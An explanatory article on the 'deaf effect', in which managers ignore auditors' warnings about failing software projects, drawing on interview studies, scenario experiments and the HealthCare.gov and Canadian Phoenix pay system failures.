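# The deaf effect: when managers ignore reported bad news on software projects

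## What is the deaf effect, and where does the idea come from?

The deaf effect occurs when a decision maker fails to hear, heed or act on a report that a project is failing. The manager in charge continues the project despite bad news from someone who has examined it, and the organisation keeps paying for work that is unlikely to succeed. Researchers in information systems, the study of how organisations build and use computer systems, named the effect in the late 1990s and have studied it mostly in software projects. They call the person who brings the news the messenger and the manager who receives it the project owner. In their studies, the messenger is usually an internal auditor.

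Keil (1998), in *Blowing the Whistle*, gives an example from an interview with an auditor. The general auditor at one company recommended in many reports that management kill a system, but senior management let it continue.

The deaf effect is part of a larger subject, escalation of commitment, which means continuing to put resources into a project despite evidence that it is failing. Keil and Mähring (2010), in *Is Your Project Turning into a Black Hole?*, compare large computing projects that escalate to black holes, which absorb matter and energy and give back little or nothing, and note that projects get into this state one day at a time. Escalation has many causes, including the sunk cost effect (we have invested too much to quit) and the completion effect (we are too close to quit), both listed by Sarens and Nuijten (2016) in *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers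 turn a deaf ear*. Software projects seem especially prone to escalation because nobody can see how much of a program exists, the requirements keep changing and the benefits are hard to count. In the 1990s, Keil and a colleague surveyed information-systems audit professionals and estimated from their answers that 30–40% of all projects escalate, though this figure depends on the auditors' own judgement of which projects had escalated.

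Escalation can happen without a messenger, as when a manager misreads a budget and keeps spending. Sarens and Nuijten use the term "deaf effect" only when an independent messenger has told the decision maker, in good time, that the project should change course or stop. This rules out the most innocent explanation for continuing, which is that nobody had told the manager.

Researchers distinguish the deaf effect from the "mum effect", the reluctance of staff to report bad news. In the deaf effect, someone reports the bad news but managers ignore it.

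### The internal auditor's job

An internal auditor is an employee who examines the organisation's own operations and reports on them to its management. Sarens and Nuijten quote the definition used by the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, which calls the work an "independent objective assurance and consulting activity". Assurance means checking whether the organisation manages its risks and controls properly, and consulting means advising managers on how to improve. On a software project, the auditor may sit in on design and development, raise concerns about controls and recommend changes. The auditor has no operational responsibility for the project, and so has less reason than the project manager to defend it.

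Auditors can only make recommendations, and somebody else decides whether to follow them. One auditor in Keil's interviews complained that internal auditors also have limited independence because they work for the organisation they audit, and that one who reports to the person running the project will probably say nothing. External auditors and consultants, who work under contract, are less likely to keep quiet for this reason.

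Until the late 1990s, according to Sarens and Nuijten, auditors mostly acted as inspectors, and managers thought of them as police officers. Since 1999 the profession has added collaboration to inspection. Some managers may therefore see the auditor as a partner who helps the project succeed, and others as an opponent who exposes its failings.

Auditors consider reporting bad news part of their job. In the survey from the 1990s, their average agreement with the statement that they should detect and report escalation was 4.13 on a five-point scale.

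### What the auditors said

The idea of the deaf effect came from telephone interviews on a different subject. Mark Keil, of Georgia State University, wanted to know how organisations turn troubled software projects around or sensibly abandon them. He drew on a pool of 75 information-systems auditors who had answered a mail survey in 1995 and agreed to a follow-up, and he stopped after 42 interviews, when new ones no longer revealed new patterns. Each auditor chose one project and discussed it for 30 to 60 minutes. In about 30 of the interviews, the conversation turned to whether anyone had blown the whistle and what happened as a result.

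Managers are not always deaf to warnings. One audit manager feared that a new system could crash the company's core business processes and told the audit director, and the board of directors eventually cancelled the project. Keil and Robey (1999), in *Turning Around Troubled Software Projects*, also report interviews with 42 auditors, almost certainly the same ones, and found that in most cases people such as senior managers, internal auditors or outside consultants had prompted the change of course.

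But many of the auditors told Keil a different story. An outside reviewer tried to tell executives how serious a project's condition was, but thought they did not believe it because the head of information systems, the operations manager and the project manager were all telling them otherwise. At another company, a vice president assured the chief executive that there was no problem while the auditor on the project team was reporting one. The team began sending memos to executives above the vice president, and the company later fired him. Appealing to senior managers did not always help. One auditor wrote many reports and pushed the matter as high as possible, until the managers offered the auditor lunch and thanks and said "we really won't be needing you anymore". Another had blown the whistle once before "and wound up standing on the unemployment line", and would not do it again with a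 house and a family to support.

These stories show that managers do disregard auditors' warnings and what this looks like to the auditor. They cannot show how often it happens. Keil writes that senior management "frequently" ignored auditors but gives no count, and the auditors were volunteers who picked their own cases. Nobody interviewed the managers, either. Some of them may have had reasonable grounds for doubting the auditor, which would be hard to learn by interviewing only the auditor.

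### The reasons on offer, and a dispute about dates

Keil suggested two motives for ignoring signs of trouble. The executive avoids having to deal with a difficult problem, and may also not want to be associated with a failing project. He found a further explanation in Helga Drummond's study of Taurus, a project to automate the settlement of trades at the London Stock Exchange. The exchange's chief executive had concluded that the project should end, but the other decision makers fought to find a reason to continue. Drummond argued that they clung to a myth about why the system was indispensable, and that a messenger needs enough power to replace such a myth with a new one. Unlike the auditors' stories, this case involved a senior messenger, so low rank can't be the whole explanation for why warnings are ignored, though it may make them easier to dismiss.

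The auditors' own explanations mostly concerned the standing of their departments. One said that banks have large audit staffs and managers who listen carefully. The same auditor had worked at a smaller company where the audit department was "like a joke". Managers there responded to serious findings by promising to study the issue and set up a task force, but never really pursued it. The audit manager whose warning did stop a project partly credited approaching the project's managers as a team player rather than a policeman.

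Later papers disagree about when the term began. Cuellar (2007), in *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, credits it to a 2001 article by Keil and Robey, and adds that they did not hypothesise reasons for the effect. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors*, an experiment on whether support from top management makes managers listen, dates the term to a 1999 article and quotes its definition, in which actors "turn a deaf ear to signs of trouble".

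The earlier date, 1999, is the better one, since the 2001 article itself cites previous work when it introduces the phrase. But the term is slightly older than either date. Keil's May 1998 paper for the *IS Audit and Control Journal* contains the same words about signs of trouble, followed by "We call this the 'deaf effect'". The phrase entered the research literature with the 1999 article, and the 2001 article discussed it more fully, drawing on the same interviews. Cuellar's remark about reasons is also mistaken, because both the 1998 paper and the 2001 article give the motives of avoiding a hard problem and keeping one's distance from a failure. Cuellar could fairly have said that nobody had tested these motives.

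### From stories to a theory

Testing the idea required a tighter definition. Later researchers quote the one in Cuellar's (2009) doctoral dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, which Keil supervised. It defines the deaf effect as occurring when a decision maker does not hear, ignores or overrules a report of bad news and continues a failing course of action. This is narrower than the 1998 wording in one respect, since "signs of trouble" could include a missed deadline that nobody mentions, whereas someone has to make a report. It is also quite broad, because failing to hear a warning is very different from taking it in and overruling it. Sarens and Nuijten later used the definition's three verbs to classify what auditors had encountered in the field.

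The word "failing" in the definition causes trouble because anyone applying it must already know that the project was going wrong. A manager who dismisses a false alarm does not count as deaf, although that manager may have had the same information and made the same decision as one who dismisses an accurate warning.

The early researchers borrowed their theory of why warnings fail from work on whistle-blowing. In *Effective Whistle-Blowing*, Near and Miceli (1995) complained that hardly anyone had studied what makes whistle-blowers effective at getting wrongdoing stopped. As *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* restates their answer, effectiveness depends mainly on the credibility and power of the whistle-blower and of the person who receives the complaint. The support available to the whistle-blower and to the wrongdoer, the nature of the wrongdoing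 and the nature of the organisation also strengthen or weaken the result.

Reporting bad news on a software project is not a perfect example of whistle-blowing. A late and bloated project is seldom wrongdoing, and an auditor who reports on it is doing an assigned job. If anything, the assignment should help by giving the auditor some authority, so under Near and Miceli's model auditors should be effective whistle-blowers. The deaf effect was worth explaining because managers disregard them anyway.

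Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) reported the first experiment on the deaf effect in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*. They took their hypotheses from this theory and varied the auditor's credibility. Cuellar then combined the theory with Jonathan Evans's psychological account of reasoning, in which people first pick out what seems relevant to a problem, quickly and without much reflection, and then reason carefully only about that. On this account, if a manager never judges a warning relevant to the decision, its quality hardly matters. Researchers call this judgement perceived relevance.

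### How a scenario experiment works

Researchers cannot use interviews to separate the effect of the messenger's credibility from the effects of everything else that differs between two companies. In a scenario experiment, each participant reads a short description of a project and decides what to do as its manager. The researchers write several versions that differ only in selected passages and randomly assign one to each participant.

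*Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* illustrates the method. Its participants, 93 postgraduate accounting students at a Belgian university, imagined that they owned a computing project at an insurance company. In the scenario, an internal auditor named Mr Johnson had found serious issues and recommended that they redirect the project. Some students read that he had a long history of exposing project failings and embarrassing project owners, and others that he had a long history of helping owners manage risks. The researchers also varied whether top management gave auditors strong or weak support, which made four versions. After they discarded 15 unusable forms, 78 remained, or roughly 20 per version. Because the researchers assigned students to versions at random, a difference between the groups in willingness to continue must come from the wording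 or from luck, and statistical tests estimate how easily luck alone could have produced it.

The obvious objection is that the participants were not managers. They had about three months of work experience on average, answered in the last 20 minutes of a class, and had never had to defend the project to a board. The researchers reply that an earlier experiment gave consistent results with students and practitioners, and that a uniform group in a controlled setting suits theory testing. That seems a fair reason to trust the direction of the effect, but a much weaker reason to trust its size, because a manager in a real company weighs a warning against months of other reports and their own career interests.

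### How to read a path coefficient

Many of these experiments report their results as path coefficients. The researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each supposed cause to its supposed effect, then estimate a number for every arrow. A simple version of the early model has two:

perceived relevance = *a* × credibility + error

decision to stop = *b* × perceived relevance + error

The numbers *a* and *b* are the path coefficients. Researchers normally first convert every variable to units of its standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread around their average. If *a* were 0.50, for example, perceived relevance would tend to be half a standard deviation higher when credibility is one standard deviation higher. Where several arrows point at the same variable, each coefficient describes the effect of one cause with the others held constant. Zero means no relation, and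 values usually lie between −1 and 1.

Credibility's effect on the decision through relevance is the product of the coefficients along that path. If *b* is 0.40, the effect is 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. On a seven-point scale of willingness to stop, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that is 0.3 of a point.

The sign of a coefficient depends on how the researchers defined the outcome. In the 2006 experiment, the outcome was a decision to discontinue the project, so a positive coefficient for perceived relevance means less deafness. In the Belgian experiment, the outcome was willingness to continue, so a positive coefficient means more deafness.

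The arrows also differ in how strong their evidence is, even within one experiment. Cuellar put 105 undergraduates in the role of a project leader who had to decide whether to launch a system or hold it for further testing. He manipulated the reporter's credibility and role prescription (whether reporting on the project was part of the reporter's assigned job), so arrows that start from either of these rest on experimental evidence. He could only measure perceived relevance. A student who already wanted to launch might have judged the warning irrelevant for that reason, and the coefficient would look the same.

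## What do managers do when they turn a deaf ear?

Participants in a scenario experiment turn a deaf ear by marking a point on a scale, but managers in real companies also have to deal with the auditor, who works for the same organisation and will probably come back. Sarens and Nuijten asked senior internal auditors in the Netherlands what managers had done in practice, and collected eleven cases in which a manager had disregarded a warning about a computing project. *Partners or opponents* (Nuijten, Keil and colleagues, 2019) is a later, revised version of the study, with ten cases and a different account of how the auditors and managers got on afterwards.

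### How the researchers collected the cases

Sarens and Nuijten looked for auditors who confirmed that they had encountered the deaf effect on a failing project. Each auditor chose one easily recalled case in which he or she had delivered the warning. Nine of the projects belonged to financial companies and two to a public transport company. Eight of the eleven auditors had more than 20 years' experience. All of them followed their profession's standards, and none worked under the authority of the managers they warned. The researchers chose auditors with these characteristics so that neither a damaged reputation nor the auditor's place in the hierarchy could explain why the managers did not listen.

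The interviewers asked open questions, summarised the story back to the auditor as they went, and asked about anything that seemed inconsistent. The transcripts were six to ten pages each. The researchers then coded them, labelling passages so that they could be compared across interviews. In the first cycle they marked every passage that showed the deaf effect, and every action or event that seemed to affect whether the auditor and the manager were partners or opponents. In the second cycle they grouped these actions by the direction in which they pushed the relationship.

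Like Keil, Sarens and Nuijten interviewed only the auditors, not the managers. A manager who stopped taking an auditor's calls might remember them as trivial or too frequent. Sarens and Nuijten accept that memories may not match what happened, and suggest that future researchers check interviews against documents such as audit reports.

The sample also deliberately excludes cases in which the auditor took no action, the auditor turned out to be badly informed, or the project succeeded after the manager ignored the warning. Every manager in the study was therefore wrong, at least in the auditor's opinion. The cases can't be used to estimate how often managers are right to dismiss a warning, but they are better evidence of how managers do it.

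### Three ways of not listening

Sarens and Nuijten sorted the managers' behaviour by the verbs in Cuellar's definition (does not hear, ignores, overrules).

Some warnings never got the manager's attention. When one financial company was moving two IT operation centres to a single new location, the director of IT operations cancelled meetings with the auditor and stopped answering his phone calls. The auditor asked a colleague to ring instead, and the director answered "in two seconds". At another company, an executive limited meetings with the auditor to ten minutes and told him to take any problems to the project team.

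The researchers compare such managers to people so absorbed in a book that they pay no attention to what is going on around them. This partly fits the IT director, who was new in his job and busy with urgent problems in daily operations. But it doesn't explain why he picked up the phone for a colleague. He seems to have known roughly what the auditor would say and avoided hearing it. Better timing may be enough to reach a busy manager, but presumably not one who is avoiding the news.

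Other managers heard the warning but decided that it didn't matter, often because they doubted that the auditor knew enough. When the same IT director did respond, he asked the auditor, "How could you know?" and said that the auditor was too far from the project and had listened to someone who was not properly informed. A manager at the transport company told the head of internal audit that the subject was very complicated and that auditors lacked the knowledge and skills to judge it. Managers disputed the auditor's credibility in five of the eleven cases, and no auditor disputed a manager's.

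Sarens and Nuijten think that disputing the auditor's credibility let these managers feel justified in ignoring the message. If so, managers sometimes decide not to act and then find the auditor unconvincing, which is the reverse of the usual explanation. Interviews can't show which came first. The managers may also occasionally have been right to doubt the auditor, since someone with long experience in auditing may not know a particular system well.

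Managers overrule a warning when they understand it but make sure it has no effect, which can look much like cooperation. On a project to redesign payment processes, the steering committee (the managers directing the project) did not discuss an auditor's note about major concerns before the note needed updating. The auditor had to collect new data and interview the project staff again. Sarens and Nuijten describe him as trapped in his own procedures, since an auditor who believes in careful work can't easily refuse to check whether the facts have changed. Asking for current information is reasonable, especially on a project that changes every week, but it becomes a way to silence the auditor when the committee lets each version go out of date before discussing it.

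An auditor at an insurance subsidiary was treated with even more courtesy. The risk director invited him to a prestigious office, listened kindly to his concerns and stressed how happy he was that someone was doing this kind of audit. The auditor took a while to realize that these meetings kept his message away from the project, and that he was "just talking to a wall". In two other cases the manager never responded to the audit report. Under the company's procedures, the auditor's concerns could not gain formal status without a response, so they remained pending. One of these auditors was still waiting when the researchers interviewed him.

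The same manager can use more than one of the three forms of deafness. The IT director avoided the auditor and disputed his knowledge. The managers at the insurance subsidiary thanked the auditor for his message, which they never meant to take seriously, and then steered him into harmless meetings. An auditor who gets past one form may therefore run into another.

### How the warnings finally got through

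One auditor was reviewing a new platform to connect a financial company's critical applications. He had rearranged his priorities to examine the project plans as soon as they were available, because he felt this would help the project succeed. The manager responsible was an interim appointment who did not know the company's procedures, had other projects and relied on the project manager. When the auditor finally got a meeting, the manager had not read his note and asked why the auditor was bothering him with details. The auditor felt pushed into the role of a policeman. He took the matter higher, and the company eventually redirected the project after a second opinion confirmed the issues he had raised.

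The second opinion apparently contained the same bad news. It may have counted for more because it came from someone who wasn't already arguing with the manager, or because two people who agree are less likely to be wrong than one. The second is a good reason to change one's mind, although a manager who had read the first note might have done so sooner.

The sponsor of a new insurance processing system had an impressive business record but was unfamiliar with large computing projects. Managers ignored warnings for a long time, and at one point the manager's side threatened the auditor. A small group of directors who trusted one another found a way out when they met. They set aside their earlier positions, stopped asking why the trouble had happened, and discussed what to do next. A small team from audit, business and IT then drew up a plan that redirected the project without damaging any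 relationships or causing any executive to lose face.

Under this approach, directors who agree not to ask why a project went wrong may not learn much from it. But the question of blame had probably helped keep the project going. The sponsor had a strong reason to reject the warning as long as accepting it meant accepting responsibility for the failure.

The insurance subsidiary was redesigning the system and processes it used to manage its insurance portfolio, and a failure would close its business. After the friendly meetings, the auditor eventually went back to his formal role and reported that the project would not achieve its original scope. The programme manager rang him and threatened to ruin his career if he kept reporting this to his superiors. The audit concerns still reached the parent company's top executives through the regular procedures, and they halted the project. The subsidiary's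 business closed, and its executive director retired early.

The managers there may have fully understood the warning. If stopping the project meant closing the business, they had little to lose by continuing, even with a small chance of success. The parent company, however, was paying for the project and had other uses for the money. The warning was heard because a reporting line bypassed the people whose jobs depended on the project.

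In another case, the manager eventually turned against the project. He was a business executive who had given full responsibility for a new customer information system to a programme director with an impressive track record, and having such a large project was part of the executive's prestige. When the company's top executives decided to cut the project's budget, he realised that his only argument for continuing was his confidence in the programme director. He joined the auditors in criticising the project and let the top executives end it.

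The other seven cases ended as follows.

| Project | What changed the situation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Move of two IT operation centres | The auditor went to the director's boss | The company replaced the director and halted the project |
| Risk-monitoring project at a financial company | The auditor went up the hierarchy and kept talking informally with the executive | The company replaced the managers responsible and restructured the project |
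| Redesign of payment processes | The executive director of payments stepped in | The company replaced the IT project manager and restructured the project |
| Capacity management system for public transport | Executives discussed the formal audit findings | The project's own executive took action |
| New access point for a transport network | The head of internal audit intervened | Managers agreed to improve project standards in general, but had not followed up |
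| Key management system for payments | The auditors decided not to demand a halt, and monitored the risks themselves | The project went ahead, and the auditors later handed the monitoring back |
| Risk governance system after a merger | The auditor reported to the top executives | The company replaced the project manager and the executive director, and restructured the project |

All eleven auditors took their concerns to someone higher up, which suggests that repeating the warning to the same manager was seldom enough. It does not show that appealing to a superior usually works, because the researchers left out auditors who took no action, and the participants may have preferred to recall cases with a clear ending. In the cases of the access point and the key management system, the manager may never have accepted the warning.

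The outcomes also help explain the managers' behaviour. In five of the eleven cases a manager lost a post or retired early, so these managers had reason to fear for their jobs, as Keil's auditors did. In two cases the project manager's incentives also depended on delivering on schedule, so a warning that led to a delay would have cost her money even if it saved the company a great deal.

### Partners, opponents and misunderstandings

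Sarens and Nuijten also wanted to know how the relationship between the auditor and the manager developed after the manager turned a deaf ear. They took their categories, partners and opponents, from a 1997 theory of management by Davis, Schoorman and Donaldson. Partners believe they share goals, and they exchange information easily. Opponents believe their goals conflict, and each takes advantage of what the other does not know. According to this theory, either relationship can be stable if both people see it the same way.

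The researchers listed the actions that either side took and noted whether each one coincided with a shift in the relationship. These are some of the most common actions.

| Action | Cases | Shift towards partners | No shift | Shift towards opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going up the hierarchy | 11 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Using power and authority | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Giving more evidence and arguments | 8 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
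| Switching from informal to formal communication | 7 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Switching from formal to informal communication | 6 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Finding support from powerful or trusted people | 6 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

Presenting more evidence, which is probably what most people would try first with a sceptical manager, was associated with a worse relationship slightly more often than with a better one. The results for informal conversation were much better. However, the numbers are very small, and an auditor may well have become formal because the relationship had already broken down.

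Auditors can get results even when their relationship with the manager worsens. In six cases, the auditor went up the hierarchy and the relationship shifted towards opposition. In four of these, the company halted or restructured the project, or the manager finally acted. An auditor who wants to stay on good terms with a manager may have to accept being less effective, at least on that project.

Sarens and Nuijten describe four ways the relationship developed. On the risk governance project, the auditor and the executive saw each other as opponents throughout. The auditor had once worked for an organisation that treated auditors as partners, and found that managers there could easily disregard serious concerns. At his present company people "get easily fired" for disregarding an audit opinion, and he thought being a policeman made him much more effective. He went up the hierarchy, used his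 authority and communicated formally, as everybody expected him to. Despite the threat of dismissal, the executive did not listen at first. This was the executive who told the auditor to take his problems to the project team.

In the cases of the IT operation centre move, the connectivity platform and the transport capacity system, the auditors wanted to be partners and were slow to notice that the managers saw them as opponents. They typically supplied more detailed evidence, assuming that the managers would appreciate the help, but the managers felt criticised and did not want the details. One auditor was shocked when a manager told him to his face that he was harming the organisation. When nothing else worked, these auditors used their authority, appealed to the manager's superiors or reduced their findings to a formal rating. They regarded such managers as exceptions and still hoped to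 be partners on the next project. The head of internal audit at the transport company thought his staff were naive to expect managers to celebrate them for giving unsatisfactory ratings.

According to the researchers, the auditor and the manager remained partners in four cases because they concentrated on what the whole organisation needed. These cases include the insurance processing system, where the directors met in private, and the customer information system, where the sponsor changed sides. The auditor on the risk-monitoring project recommended walking into each other's rooms and continuing to talk. He and the head of internal audit at the transport company had also held earlier strategy sessions with managers to discuss real and hypothetical risks and how much risk the organisation would tolerate. When auditors and managers trusted each other in this way, managers could see it as help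 even when an auditor went up the hierarchy.

The remaining three auditors had worked as partners in the daily running of their projects, and then had to report that the projects were in trouble. On the key management system, the auditors thought the project manager was neglecting security, so they got more closely involved. An auditor who does this becomes useful to the project and feels responsible for it. When the auditor then questions whether the project should continue, the manager feels betrayed by a former colleague. The programme manager at the insurance subsidiary made the threat at this point. Sarens and Nuijten conclude that this kind of partnership does not help an auditor overcome the deaf effect, but that a partnership with senior managers about the organisation's goals may.

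Three of the eleven cases do not fit these groups well. Sarens and Nuijten count the connectivity platform among the cases that ended in opposition, but elsewhere report that the auditor and manager worked together better afterwards. The payments redesign belongs to the group in which partnership backfired, yet its executives came to see the auditor as more of a partner. The access point counts as a success for partnership, although the manager had still not responded. So the four patterns are useful descriptions of what can happen, but they are not a tested classification.

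Nuijten and colleagues settled on three patterns in the published version. They also sorted the auditors' actions into three categories, two of which match the auditor's roles as inspector and consultant, and followed the sequence of actions in each case until the deaf effect ended. Following the sequence seems to suit the material better than giving each case a single label, because the same auditor could start as a partner and finish as a policeman.

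In the working paper, Sarens and Nuijten advise auditors and managers to tell each other how they see their relationship before any trouble starts. This is sensible, but the study cannot show that it prevents the deaf effect, because all eleven managers turned a deaf ear and there were none who listened promptly to compare them with. Sarens and Nuijten also found no evidence on whether ignoring the auditor spoils the relationship or a bad relationship leads managers to ignore the auditor. Later researchers could test this only by running an experiment in which they assign the relationship themselves.

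## How were warnings dismissed at HealthCare.gov and in Canada's Phoenix pay system?

Two failed government projects offer better evidence than the Dutch auditors' memories, because official investigators read emails, reports and meeting notes written at the time. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) Office of Inspector General (2016) examined HealthCare.gov, the website where people in most US states could buy health insurance under the Affordable Care Act. Its staff interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents. Canada's government introduced the Phoenix pay system in 2016. The Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018) draws on interviews in nine departments and agencies and on the emails of ten senior executives.

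Both investigations began after the project had failed, so the investigators knew which warnings had turned out to be right. But they traced who had received the main warnings and so could have ignored them.

### HealthCare.gov

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 required a health insurance marketplace in every state, and the federal government had to run one for each state that did not build its own. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), an agency within the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), took charge of this work in January 2011. It hired CGI Federal to build the core of the website, which was due to open on 1 October 2013. CMS officials kept revising their policies, so the programmers often didn't know exactly what the website had to do.

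CMS received 18 documented warnings about the website between July 2011 and July 2013, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General. All 18 were detailed, formal submissions to senior leaders or project managers. The investigators do not list them individually, but the main warnings they describe are below, including two from the week before the launch.

| Date | Who warned | What the warning said | Who received it | What CMS did |
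|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 | The White House's chief information officer | Leadership was fragmented, and the project needed a chief executive | HHS and CMS officials | Gave the project to its chief operating officer in early 2013, without a formal announcement |
| January–February 2012 | CGI Federal | Its staff had little experience with the database software CMS had chosen, which could cause delays | CMS technical managers | Kept the software |
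| From February 2012 | CGI Federal, in weekly status reports | Late decisions about requirements were holding up the work | CMS staff | Went on changing the requirements |
| June–October 2012 | A technical adviser hired by CMS, in six reports | The project had serious problems, which the adviser laid out in explicit detail | The CMS Administrator, who heads the agency, and the leaders of its marketplace policy office | Tried some corrections, but did not see them through |
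| September 2012 into 2013 | The firm TurningPoint Global Solutions, in eleven reports | The code had many defects, and planning for the website's capacity was inadequate | CMS technical staff only | Noted poor performance, but did not issue CGI Federal with a formal corrective plan |
| Early 2013 | The consultancy McKinsey, hired by the HHS Secretary | CMS needed to manage the project better | Senior CMS officials only | Did not pass the findings to technical staff |
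| 24 September 2013 | CMS's chief information security officer | The core system did not reasonably meet security requirements | The Administrator and other senior officials | Authorised the system for six months, on conditions |
| 26 September 2013 | CMS technical officials, after a test | The website could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned | The contractor that supplied computing capacity | Doubled the capacity within days |

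The website opened on time and began to fail within two hours. About 250,000 people were using it at once, five times the number CMS had expected, but the software was also faulty. Only six people applied and chose a plan that day. CMS, its contractors and a team of outside engineers had the website working much better by 1 December, and 5.4 million people had selected a plan by the end of the first enrolment period.

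### Which warnings reached the head of CMS?

The Administrator received the technical adviser's reports and McKinsey's recommendations. By January 2013, the advice CMS leaders heard most often was to put one person or office in charge and to stop revising policy. This fits the deaf effect well, because at least eight months before the launch, outsiders with no project of their own to defend had told the head of the agency to change course.

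CMS did act on the advice about leadership. It put its chief operating officer in charge, but gave the new leader no clear responsibilities on the project and left the deputy's job vacant until November 2013. CMS never formally told the staff about the appointment, and they later said that "the group sort of knew". This looks like the empty cooperation in some of the Dutch cases, but the CMS leaders may have sincerely thought they had dealt with the problem. If so, they had less reason to listen the next time someone raised it.

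Other warnings stopped at lower levels. TurningPoint's reports on the code went to technical staff, and McKinsey's recommendations went to senior officials. The deputy chief information officer, who led the technical work on the website, reported that the technical staff did not know what McKinsey had found. CGI Federal's managers followed the usual chain of command, so they raised the delays in their weekly reports but did not alert the Administrator directly. One of them said afterwards, "We should have been more emphatic in warning CMS of the risks of launching". The Administrator can't have been deaf to warnings like these, but the technical staff may have been, since they knew about the defective code and could have put more pressure on the contractor.

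Even less information reached the top as the launch approached. In July 2013, CMS examined an early part of the website, a fairly simple system for creating accounts, and found 105 defects a week after it should have opened. But many of the staff who knew how badly the project was going were reluctant to tell their leaders. Their emails show that they still expected to succeed and saw little benefit in causing alarm. They were also too busy to answer questions. HHS technology officials asked CMS for more information that summer and did not get it. This failure to pass on bad news is called the mum effect, and it occurred in the same organisation at the same time as the deaf effect.

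An official in the marketplace policy office called the failure of the account system "our first inkling into how bad things were". Yet the technical adviser had sent that office's leaders six reports the year before. The official may never have seen them, or may have found a product that visibly did not work more convincing than written reports.

There is little evidence that anyone formally advised CMS to postpone the launch. The investigators found no formal discussion of delay between January and October 2013, and CGI Federal did not ask for a delay because it assumed CMS would refuse. Senior leaders therefore disregarded, or only half followed, advice to run the project differently, but they did not overrule 18 recommendations not to launch.

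They responded much better to the two warnings in September. The Administrator authorised the system on condition that CMS completed the security tests and monitored it continuously, and CMS did further testing in December. When a test showed that the website had too little capacity, officials drove straight to the contractor's offices, and the contractor rented planes to fetch equipment. Each warning concerned a specific problem that CMS could address without moving the launch date. The earlier advice would have required the agency to reorganise itself, which may be partly why its leaders did so little about it.

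### Phoenix

Canada's government decided in 2009 to replace the 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies. Public Services and Procurement Canada (PSPC), the department in charge, also moved the pay work of 46 of these organisations to a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. It expected the changes to save about $70 million a year, mostly by employing fewer pay advisers, the specialists who process pay and correct errors.

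Three PSPC executives ran the project. In 2012, IBM, the main contractor, told PSPC that the system would cost $274 million, but the approved budget was $155 million. The executives removed or postponed more than 100 important functions, including retroactive pay processing, and cut the planned gap between the two launch stages from seven months to two. They did not consider asking for more money. They then received the following warnings.

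| Date | Source of the warning | What it showed | What the executives or PSPC did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2015 | Preparations for a trial in one department | Major defects affected critical functions, and the system was unstable | Cancelled the trial, because there was no time to reschedule it without delaying the launch |
| July 2015 | The Miramichi centre's workload | Each adviser could handle about 150 employees' pay files, when PSPC had expected 200 | Kept the plan to double the centre's workload |
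| January 2016 | Checklists from departments and agencies | Errors in transferred data put hundreds of employees at risk of wrong pay or none | Reported in February that the departments were ready |
| Late January 2016 | 14 departments and agencies | Testing was incomplete and unsuccessful, training was poor, and Miramichi could not process pay accurately and on time | Told other departments' leaders that it had solved the problems or had procedures for solving them |
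| 11 February 2016 | The consultancy Gartner | Phoenix might not pay people accurately and on time | Did not consider the findings before the launch |

The figures from Miramichi should have been especially hard to dismiss, because checking them took only arithmetic. The centre had 460 advisers, so at 150 files each it could handle 69,000 files. PSPC had already given it 92,000 and planned to send another 92,000 once Phoenix was running. Each adviser would then have 400 files, more than two and a half times as many as they could manage. The executives still expected the new software to make up the difference.

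PSPC introduced Phoenix in 34 departments and agencies on 24 February 2016 and in the remaining 67 on 21 April. About 30% of employees had errors in their 6 April 2016 pay, and by April 2017 this had risen to 51%. In June 2017, the government had over $520 million in outstanding pay errors, counting both overpayments and underpayments.

The 6 April payday came two weeks before the second stage of the launch, so the first stage could have served as a warning. The 2018 audit did not examine what happened after Phoenix went live, so it does not establish how much the executives knew about the errors before the second stage. The original gap of seven months would have given them much more time to find out.

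### What did the Deputy Minister know?

The Deputy Minister, the civil servant who headed PSPC, was responsible for making sure somebody oversaw the project. On 18 February 2016, six days before the launch, the executives told him that everything was ready. Their briefing documents did not mention any of the significant problems they knew about, and they did not tell him about Gartner's findings.

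The three executives, or people who reported to them, chaired nearly all of PSPC's many committees for the project. Information about the project therefore reached the Deputy Minister only through the executives. The department's internal auditors, the type of messenger that deaf effect researchers have studied most, could have given him an independent view. PSPC's files showed plans for four internal audits of Phoenix, but the auditors did not carry out any of them.

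The executives commissioned an outside review of Phoenix from S.i. Systems. They helped write the reviewers' questions and approved the interview list, which included only project staff. The reviewers reported significant concerns about contingency plans, future software upgrades and security, but still concluded on 27 January that Phoenix was ready.

Gartner's review was more independent because another part of the government, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, had ordered it after departments raised concerns. Gartner advised starting with a few departments that had simple pay needs and running the old system alongside Phoenix as a backup. The Secretariat sent the report to PSPC before the launch, but the Deputy Minister received no information from the Secretariat on the project's status.

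At a meeting on 29 January, PSPC gave the leaders of other departments a softened account. It told more than 30 deputy and associate deputy ministers that Phoenix had over 100 outstanding defects, but assured them that staff could work around these manually. Their committee could give advice but had no power to challenge the decision.

The project's formal documents gave the three executives the power to decide whether to launch. They turned a deaf ear to the warnings they received and went ahead. The Deputy Minister did not turn a deaf ear, because the executives never passed the warnings on to him.

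### Why did the managers go ahead?

Both groups of managers treated the launch date as fixed, although neither had to. The law required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January 2014, but some CMS staff and contractors wrongly believed that it also set the launch date of 1 October. CMS had already moved the date once, in 2012, from July to October. Some staff feared that moving it again would help opponents in Congress repeal the Affordable Care Act. In Canada, the clearest evidence is that the executives cancelled the trial after learning that the system had major defects. The trial was the best chance to test the system in real use, but holding it would have meant postponing the launch.

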